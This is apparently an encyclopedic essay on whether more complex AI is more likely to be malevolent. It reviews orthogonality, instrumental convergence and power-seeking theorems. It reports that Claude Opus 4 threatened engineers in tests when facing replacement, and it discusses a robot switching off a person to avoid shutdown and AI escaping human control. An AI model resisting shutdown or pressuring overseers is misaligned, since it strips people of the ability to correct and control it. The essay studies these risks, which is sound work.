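# Does greater AI complexity bring a greater risk of malevolence?

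## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more likely to be malevolent as it nears or passes human-level complexity is old in fiction and common in public debate. Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The claim rarely appears in quite this form in the technical literature. A similar claim usually appears instead, and people then wrongly treat evidence for that claim as evidence for this one.

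"More complex AI is more dangerous" can mean at least four things:

1. A more complex system is more likely to want to harm people.
2. A more complex system is more likely to act harmfully, for whatever reason.
3. A more complex system does more damage when it acts harmfully.
4. A more complex system is harder for people to catch and correct.

Only the statement about wanting harm concerns malevolence. The others could all be true of a system with no ill will, and some could be true while others are false. For example, each generation of models might misbehave less often than the last but do more harm each time. Researchers use "propensity" to mean how often a system acts in a certain way when it has the chance. Much confusion comes from treating evidence that a system can do something as evidence of its propensity to do it.

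Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, call it evident that danger "only compounds with more complexity and sophistication of the machine". Their next sentence is about a completely benign machine in the wrong hands, so they are claiming that danger grows with complexity, not that malice does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, think it is too simple even to infer more danger from more capability, since the outcome also depends on what people permit a system to do and on its safeguards.

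### Complexity, capability, generality, autonomy

Complexity is how large and intricate a system is. Today's language models are neural networks, whose complexity is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Capability is what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes. The two have often risen together, so people use the words interchangeably, but sometimes one rises without the other.

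In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released a model with 27 billion parameters. Its previous open flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the new model beat the older one on every major coding test. The margin was narrow on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults to repair (77.2 against 76.2), and wide on SkillsBench (48.2 against 30.0). However, the older model uses only 17 billion of its parameters at each step, so by that count it is the smaller of the two. Two earlier models from the same developers are easier to compare because both use all their parameters at each step. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-32B-Base beat Qwen2.5-72B-Base on 10 of 15 tests with less than half the parameters.

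Larger models do still store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a large set of models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution opened. Across 93 models of known size, the share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Release date made no detectable difference. Better training can fit more reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but a model can't deduce a founding year, so it has to store it. A larger network therefore holds more facts but isn't always more capable. Neither result bears on what the network is inclined to do.

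Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle. A chess program that can beat any living player but do nothing else has little generality. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly autonomous, though it is neither complex nor very capable. Autonomy depends heavily on the software around a model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls scaffolding. A developer can connect a chat model to a web browser, a memory and a command line without changing any of its parameters. This turns the model into an agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal.

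### Human-equivalent in what?

The claim also needs a threshold, but neither complexity nor capability provides a clear one. For complexity, there is no agreed way to convert parameters into equivalent parts of a brain, because artificial neurons only loosely resemble biological ones.

Researchers define the relevant level of capability differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This standard requires greater skill across a narrower range of tasks.

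AI systems have not approached either line evenly. Bengio and colleagues describe the systems' abilities as "jagged". When that assessment came out in February 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but they still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and a small error could derail them during a long task. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

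Parts of that picture are already out of date. By late 2026 the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that had been open for decades. But the same model can still be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so there is no single date when AI passes human level. Anyone who thinks that malevolence begins at human level has to specify which abilities they mean.

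Researchers can still test the claim by dropping the threshold and looking for a trend. They can compare small models with large ones, or old models with new ones, to see whether hostile behaviour becomes more common.

### Malevolence, indifference, error and misuse

Malevolence here means having harm to others as an aim. It differs from error, misuse and indifference, which could also cause a blackout in a city where an AI agent runs the power grid. The agent makes an error if, as in an example from Shah and colleagues, it overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. If a hacker uses an AI system to bring the grid down, that is misuse, and the ill will is the hacker's. The agent is indifferent if its only aim is to cut the operator's costs and it disconnects a district that is expensive to serve, giving no weight to what happens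 to the residents. It would be malevolent if it blacked out the district in order to make the residents suffer.

An agent that causes a blackout out of indifference can look the same to the people affected as one that does so out of malevolence, but different things would stop them. The indifferent agent would have no reason to refuse another plan that achieved its goal just as easily and kept the power on. The malevolent agent would refuse because it wants the harm that the blackout causes.

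The technical vocabulary obscures this distinction. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developers and users did not intend, with or without ill will. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by who, if anyone, is the adversary, and under misalignment the adversary is the AI. Their definition does not require enmity, however. It requires only that the system knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a system that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good.

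*Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses "malign" in a similarly weak sense that does not require hatred. An agent is malign if achieving its goals would be devastating by any human's standards, and one example is a system whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue. Counting every "malign" or "adversarial" AI in the literature as evidence for the malevolence claim would greatly overstate its support.

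Another reason to treat misuse separately is that some remedies for misalignment may make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Even a system with no malice of its own will help malicious people if it faithfully does what its users want, unless something else prevents it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also hold that, in principle, some approaches to alignment avoid raising this risk.

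### Where a model's dispositions could come from

The way developers build language models limits where any desire to do harm could come from.

The first stage is pre-training. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in each document. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's attempts and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well.

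Any of these stages could give a model a disposition. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives one detailed account of how this happens. It starts from the point that predicting human writing requires some model of the people in it. A base model can therefore write as a huge range of characters, real and fictional, decent and vicious. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the temperament a user encounters depends mostly on which character the training has selected.

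In one example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a few words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and left the sentence unfinished. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal. The example is decent evidence about where the content of a bad goal can come from. It is very weak evidence that Claude had such a goal, because the opening words made a villainous continuation almost inevitable.

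Other work supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to character traits. In the model OLMo-3, they were present within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and later training changed how the traits showed without erasing the directions. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters. The characters' traits could carry over to the Assistant, even though the stories gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant was like.

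Anthropic now applies this reasoning to its own product. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Euronews (2026) reports that the company believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This explanation warrants some caution because it is a developer's account of its own model. If it is right, popular stories about malevolent AI helped cause the behaviour that people now cite to support those stories.

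Size plays no direct part in this account. A larger network can presumably represent more characters in finer detail, including villains, but training determines which of them answers the user. However, reinforcement learning may strengthen habits that no character in the text had, because those habits score well. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. They leave open whether a model might have some agency of its own apart from the Assistant, and they say the effect of scale still needs study.

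### The machine that turns on its makers

In a familiar story, a machine becomes conscious, decides it will no longer tolerate its makers, and attacks them. In the newspaper article *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) connects this story with Mary Shelley's novel. He rejects the fear that machines will grow "ever-more clever", like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, until they overwhelm humanity.

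The reasoning behind the story usually goes unstated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that takes the risk from advanced AI very seriously, set it out in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) in order to reject it. The reasoning is roughly that greater intelligence makes AI more human-like, until it can feel pride, resentment, anger or greed. These feelings make it unwilling to accept human control, so it rebels. This reasoning gives grounds to expect malevolence only if greater intelligence does bring human emotions.

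Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave a different argument against the story in November 2014. His Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, traces the fear through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*. Brooks argued that being evil towards humans takes both an intent to do something and an understanding of human goals, motivations and behaviour, and that the machines of the day had neither. A Roomba about to run into a person doesn't distinguish that person from a chair. Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", and said that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years.

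Brooks denies that malevolent AI is near, but he concedes one link between malevolence and complexity: a system too simple to represent people cannot want them hurt. On this argument, malice requires capability, but it doesn't follow that capability produces malice.

Parts of the timetable have also held up better than others. Marks and colleagues show a base model continuing an office story in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the same job. Writing this story involves keeping track of what each person wants and knows. Whether or not that ability counts as understanding in Brooks's sense, it is well beyond a lizard's, and it arrived in about a decade. The other ingredient, intent to harm, requires separate evidence.

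The philosopher John Searle went further than Brooks. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Searle argues that malice requires real motives, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers, which lack consciousness, therefore pose no danger of rising up by themselves. Even if this argument rules out malice, it doesn't rule out harm, because a program that plans well could treat people as resources or as competition without feeling anything about them.

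Stephen Hawking made the same point to a much larger audience in October 2015, when he answered questions from the public. A teacher asked about "The Terminator Conversation" that comes up in every class on AI, and Hawking replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). His example was someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who might flood an anthill without hating ants. He told other questioners that a designed AI, unlike an evolved one, can in principle have any drives or goals. Philosophers call a version of this idea the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, a machine's intelligence does not by itself determine whether it will wish anyone harm.

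## Philosophical arguments on whether intelligence determines goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

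The reasoning starts from the idea that planning works the same way whatever the goal. A navigation app uses the same method to find the quickest route to a hospital as to a bank the driver intends to rob. Improving the app makes both trips faster without biasing it toward either destination. If intelligence is this kind of skill, it can serve any goal, and increasing it doesn't change the goal.

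One objection is that a clever enough system would learn things that change what it wants. It might learn that cruelty is wrong, for example, and stop being cruel. Bostrom answers by drawing on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that a glass contains poison will avoid it only if they also want to live. On Hume's view, an agent can use reasoning to work out how to get what it wants, but its wants must come from somewhere else.

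Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and Bostrom doesn't rely on it entirely. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also distinguishes being intelligent from being fully reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it would be irrational for a man to care about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so to choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom replies that such a man could still be a superb planner, and that planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

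Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The first exception is consistent with Brooks's point about the Roomba, but the thesis gives no reason to expect malice to increase with complexity once a system can hold such motives.

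### What the thesis implies about malice

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis against the expectation that a very intelligent machine will be kind, but it applies equally to the expectation that one will be cruel. Making people suffer is a final goal like any other, so if better planning doesn't give a machine kind goals, it doesn't give it this one either.

Bostrom warns against expecting human passions in machines. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an alien might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, because it would have evolved, whereas an AI need not care about such things. His examples of what an AI might want are counting the grains of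 sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi and making paperclips, none of which involves any feeling about people.

However, the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but hard to build. The thesis also doesn't give any probabilities, just as knowing that a bicycle lock accepts any four-digit code doesn't reveal how many owners choose 1234.

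*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about AI often slide from "possible" to "likely". In its informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. The sample is tiny, and some respondents may have meant only that neither strictly implies the other, but the essay's main point doesn't depend on the poll. Intelligence and goals could still be related in practice. Nearly all developers want systems that people can live with, so most advanced systems might end up with goals of that kind. Or the easiest way to build advanced AI might be to copy evolved brains, including their motives. Bostrom also expects a pattern, but a less comforting one, because he thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than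 one with human-like values.

Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still believe that smarter AI systems will in fact be more hostile. They would need to identify a cause in how people build or select those systems, because the systems' intelligence wouldn't explain the hostility.

### Could intelligence bring goodness?

Some philosophers think that intelligence and goals are related in a way that should make a more intelligent machine less likely, not more likely, to wish anyone harm.

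One version of the argument that intelligence determines goals relies on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that the argument also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover these truths, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. Internalism is the philosophical term for the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it. Häggström calls these claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of them but doesn't think anyone can rule them out.

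Moral realism and internalism are both fairly popular among philosophers. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so these figures probably overstate how many people hold both views.

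Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist doesn't deny that such a person could exist, but says the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, perhaps because they use the word without fully meaning it. In the same way, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its announcement wasn't a genuine moral judgement, not that it would refrain from killing.

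Even a machine that acted on the true morality might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's argument that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so acting on those reasons would mean killing us. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people might keep the Milky Way while the machine converted the other galaxies.

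The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, more modestly, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that a system that became good at the first would normally become good at the second. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is still different from caring about the answer. Bostrom had already granted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking.

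Dung's reply works against the claim that a superintelligence must be good. It is less effective against Railton's suggestion, which is about what usually happens when a system learns and can be settled only by evidence about learning. Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to excel at almost any objective they can score, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. But he leaves open whether developers could still do this with a system that had to master a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

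### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reaches a hopeful conclusion from premises that he thinks Bostrom accepts. He begins with the difficulty of writing down a complicated goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold any paper, or ordinary paperclips that nobody is left to use. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn its goal. Petersen argues that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

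Hume's view seems to make it impossible for a machine to learn a new final goal. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, then whatever supplied the reason looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that the machine could aim for coherence, meaning how well its possible goals fit with one another and with its beliefs. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want.

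Coherence alone wouldn't make anyone good. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. So he adds an argument about personal identity. A planner has to cooperate with its future self, or its plans will fail. Software that can copy itself has no sharp distinction between a future self and a descendant, so it should treat them alike. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the past, arguing that the machine would see itself as the successor of its designers and take their purposes as a guide to its own. A designer might be a mad scientist bent on revenge, but she inherited purposes from other people too. The machine would therefore try to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

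He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He finds each step of the argument plausible, but they all have to hold, and the argument wouldn't cover a machine whose goal was simple enough to program directly.

The step back to the designers' purposes looks especially weak. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. Understanding where a desire came from doesn't make anyone adopt the purposes of whatever produced it. The step from learning to reasoning also fits current systems badly. Language models acquire their dispositions by learning, but the training algorithm makes the changes without the model having to think about its goals.

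### Would a clever machine follow an absurd goal?

Richard Loosemore doubts that a very intelligent system would carry out a plainly absurd plan. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes from a scenario by the writer Gary Marcus in which an AI with the job of making people happy decides to connect everyone's brain to a supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure.

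Loosemore says his objection is about logic and doesn't assume that the machine shares human values. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and its programmers would be telling it that the dopamine plan resulted from such a mistake. To go ahead, it would have to treat its conclusions as certain while knowing that they weren't. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He adds that a machine that ignored such strong evidence about dopamine would probably have ignored other evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

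This argument is persuasive if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant and it has merely misunderstood them, because it would then accept the correction. But if its final goal is to maximise dopamine, it can agree that the programmers meant something else and still have no reason to stop. The programmers made the mistake when they gave it that goal. The machine would be in the same position as people who use contraception, who know that sexual desire evolved for reproduction but act on it while avoiding reproduction.

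Loosemore did better as a forecaster. He expected machines with rigid, literal goal statements to fail, and favoured systems that weigh many loose constraints at once, as neural networks do. Today's language models are much closer to those systems, and they usually understand what a person means by a request. The literal-minded genie is therefore a poor description of current AI, though this doesn't show what goals the models have. Neither side's argument involves malice, because the Nanny means well.

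Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered several ways that intelligence might lead to kindness. A system might find kindness useful, develop a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these was likely to make a system kind unless people deliberately designed it to be.

Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) summarises a talk by Joshua Fox on the same subject. Fox observed that the usefulness of kindness depends on other people's ability to watch, reward and punish, and that people may have no such power over a superintelligence. His example was the way people treat horses. Cannon thinks this is too gloomy, because the animal rights movement is gaining influence even though horses cannot enforce better treatment. But he agrees that nobody should count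 on kindness appearing by itself.

Fox's point about punishment suggests how greater capability could bring worse behaviour without any change in a system's aims. Suppose a system never cared about people but behaved well while they could switch it off. If it became too capable for them to control, it might start to pursue its aims without regard for them. Observers could easily conclude that it had become malevolent, when it was as indifferent as before and had only lost a reason to behave well.

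### Aggression as a product of evolution

Other writers explain why people expect intelligence and aggression to go together. The psychologist Steven Pinker states the orthogonality thesis simply in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby likewise wrote on a UCSB page (2023) that people imagine "primate dominance dramas" that are alien to AI. He thought people could build machines full of desire, but that doing so would be insane.

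Neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, extend this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Living things got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They also point to Asian elephants. Females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight for dominance and access to mates. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting.

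According to Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, domestication made some animals tamer and in some ways smarter at the same time, and pandas and sloths are far more intelligent than wasps. These comparisons are loose, but they are enough to show that aggression needs a cause other than intelligence. They don't show that AI will lack such a cause. Even an absence of aggression would not be entirely reassuring, since Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* argues that AI is likely to lack human empathy and fairness as well.

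Language models have not competed for mates or territory, but they learn from text by people who have. On the persona account of Marks and colleagues, they could pick up an ambitious or vengeful character from that text. This is a serious gap in the argument from evolution, which Zador and LeCun published three years before ChatGPT appeared. But the same text also contains nurses and patient teachers, and the persona account gives no reason to think that a more intelligent model would be more likely to take on the vengeful character.

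Training might also produce motives that no person has. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the fear that AI systems will acquire strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. The essay treats this risk as serious but expresses less concern than Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do, especially about systems of intermediate ability. Strange drives could be very dangerous, but there is no particular reason to expect them to include a wish to hurt people.

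Competition is another possible source of malevolence. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that competition between companies and between armed forces to develop AI amounts to natural selection, and will make AI systems selfish and eager for dominance. Whether it does should depend on which traits the competition rewards. Dog breeders selected the animals that served them well, and customers may do the same with AI, though an army might choose the more aggressive system. If AI systems ever competed to copy themselves without people choosing among them, their evolution would be much more like that of wild animals. Even then, selection would favour malice only where hurting others helped a system to spread.

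In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave LeCun a different reply. He accepted for the sake of argument that a machine has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct. He then described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the robot leaves the person alone, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If nothing else can go wrong and pressing the button carries no penalty, pressing it raises that probability to 1. The robot's best plan is therefore to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, however small.

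The Next Web (2019) reports two answers from LeCun. He said that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. He also said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful system an open-ended objective. The first answer doesn't protect someone who is in the robot's way before the coffee arrives. The second may be right, but it depends on developers being careful. In the later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout often agrees with Russell and Bengio but finds the debate confused enough to disorient a newcomer. There was little to dispute about malevolence, at least, because Russell's robot does a terrible thing without ill will and so doesn't contradict the claim that intelligence alone doesn't produce ill will.

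### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, if "intelligence" means skill at finding means to a goal. They deny that the thesis can support the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction. That argument holds that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, would be beyond human control and could have any goal, so it could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The thesis is about skill at finding means, but a machine beyond human control would need general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities and more, including the ability to reconsider goals.

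Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go-playing system, AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never seems to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why it should be capable of all the other insights but not this one. An adult playing a small child can see that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and may let the child win. A machine clever enough to find ways to win outside the game should also be able to question whether winning is what matters.

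Häggström answers that a machine built to make paperclips might well consider whether another goal, such as preserving ecosystems, would be better, and still keep its own. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and changing its goal would usually mean fewer of them. It might agree to change under a threat or for a large enough bribe. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopts the new goal, and threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip the AI finds if the machine refuses. The machine accepts because it expects this to result in more paperclips.

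Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal. Dung faces a related difficulty, since people do revise their deepest aims. He suggests that an AI's goals may be more like drives such as hunger, which people don't reason themselves out of, and that AI systems may differ from people in this respect anyway.

Müller and Cannon have found a real gap in the argument for catastrophe, which needs the further premise that a machine able to question its goals would keep them anyway. Häggström gives a good reason to accept that premise for a machine with one explicit, fixed goal. It is much less clear that the reason applies to language models, whose dispositions come from training on a vast mixture of material and may not form a single goal. Müller and Cannon say they may be wrong, and that a highly capable system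 with only the narrower kind of intelligence could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The dispute also matters for a machine that starts out malevolent. If Müller and Cannon are right, a machine that wanted people to suffer might give up that wish through reasoning, and greater general intelligence should make this easier. If Häggström is right, it would normally keep the wish, because giving it up would lead to less suffering. Greater intelligence would then make it more dangerous but no more malevolent.

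## Formal arguments that harm does not require ill will

A robot whose only goal was to water plants or file tax returns would have the same reason to press the button as Russell's coffee robot. Several writers have generalized from cases like this to the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

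The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known statement in 2012. Bostrom argued that if something would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Both writers expected a machine to try to survive, improve itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from changing, whatever those goals were. Similarly, people want more money whether they are saving for a boat or a hip operation.

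*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, since agents with different final goals will often share instrumental goals. It allows exceptions where other agents respond to what an agent wants, as in Häggström's story of the bribed paperclip machine. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and denies that keeping one's goals is a convergent instrumental goal. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't thereby failing at anything it is trying to do, because it no longer has the goal. That may be right about what counts as irrational. But a planner still has its goal while it compares its options, and a plan in which it drops the goal halfway will usually serve that goal badly.

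Survival and resources bear more directly on malevolence. A machine might buy up data centres and stop anyone from turning it off in order to develop a malaria vaccine, even though it would look like a tyrant. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think that asking whether AI will hate humanity gives little guidance about how it might do harm. They add that whether more resources are worth having depends on the system and its constraints, and that it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

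### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a theorem. Alexander Turner had reviewed the debate between LeCun and Russell under the name TurnTrout. The paper addresses a suspicion from that debate, that people expect machines to grab power only because they picture machines as human.

A small example illustrates most of the reasoning. An agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and go to one of three rooms, where it will remain. It cares only about which of these four outcomes it ends up with. Its preferences are unknown, so each outcome is assigned a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution, with ties ignored. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value. Three of the four require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. With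 *n* rooms the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91% for ten rooms and 99.9% for a thousand.

This agent has no fear of death and may attach no value to being on in itself, but it must stay on to reach three of the four outcomes it might want.

Turner and colleagues define power in the same spirit, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in a state *s*,

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

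*V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted perfectly, with later rewards counting for less. *R*(*s*) is the part it gets for already being in *s*, which it can't influence. The average is over the goals the agent might have. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

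If γ is 0, however, the agent gives no weight to the future. It compares "off" only with the corridor it would step into next, and it is equally likely to prefer either.

The theorem doesn't need independent draws. Suppose an agent values being off at 10 and the three rooms at 3, 2 and 1, so it switches itself off. Those four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, giving 24 possible agents. Six of them prefer to be off, and the other 18 prefer to stay on. The proof takes any agent that prefers to be off and swaps the value of "off" with the value of one of the rooms, which produces an agent that prefers that room. Every agent that prefers shutdown has a counterpart like this, so such agents can never outnumber those that prefer to stay on. The full theorem covers much larger environments, including ones that involve chance, provided that the wider set of options contains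 a copy of the narrower one. It guarantees only that at least as many agents prefer the wider set as the narrower one, which is weaker than the 3/4 in the small case.

In the paper's Pac-Man example, the game ends on a single frozen screen when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most ways of scoring the outcomes therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's real scoring. Keeping options open isn't hostile in itself, and it can also prevent harm. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage.

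These results apply to agents that act optimally in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems rarely act optimally in complicated settings, but they expected the main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement that agents act optimally. They went on to predict that large-scale training would produce power-seeking systems for most settings of the reward, but called the step from theory to trained systems speculation.

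### Taking resources from people the agent ignores

The off-switch argument explains why a machine might resist people. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model, in 2015, of why a machine might also take people's resources. Thorstad (2024) describes that model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* in order to criticise it.

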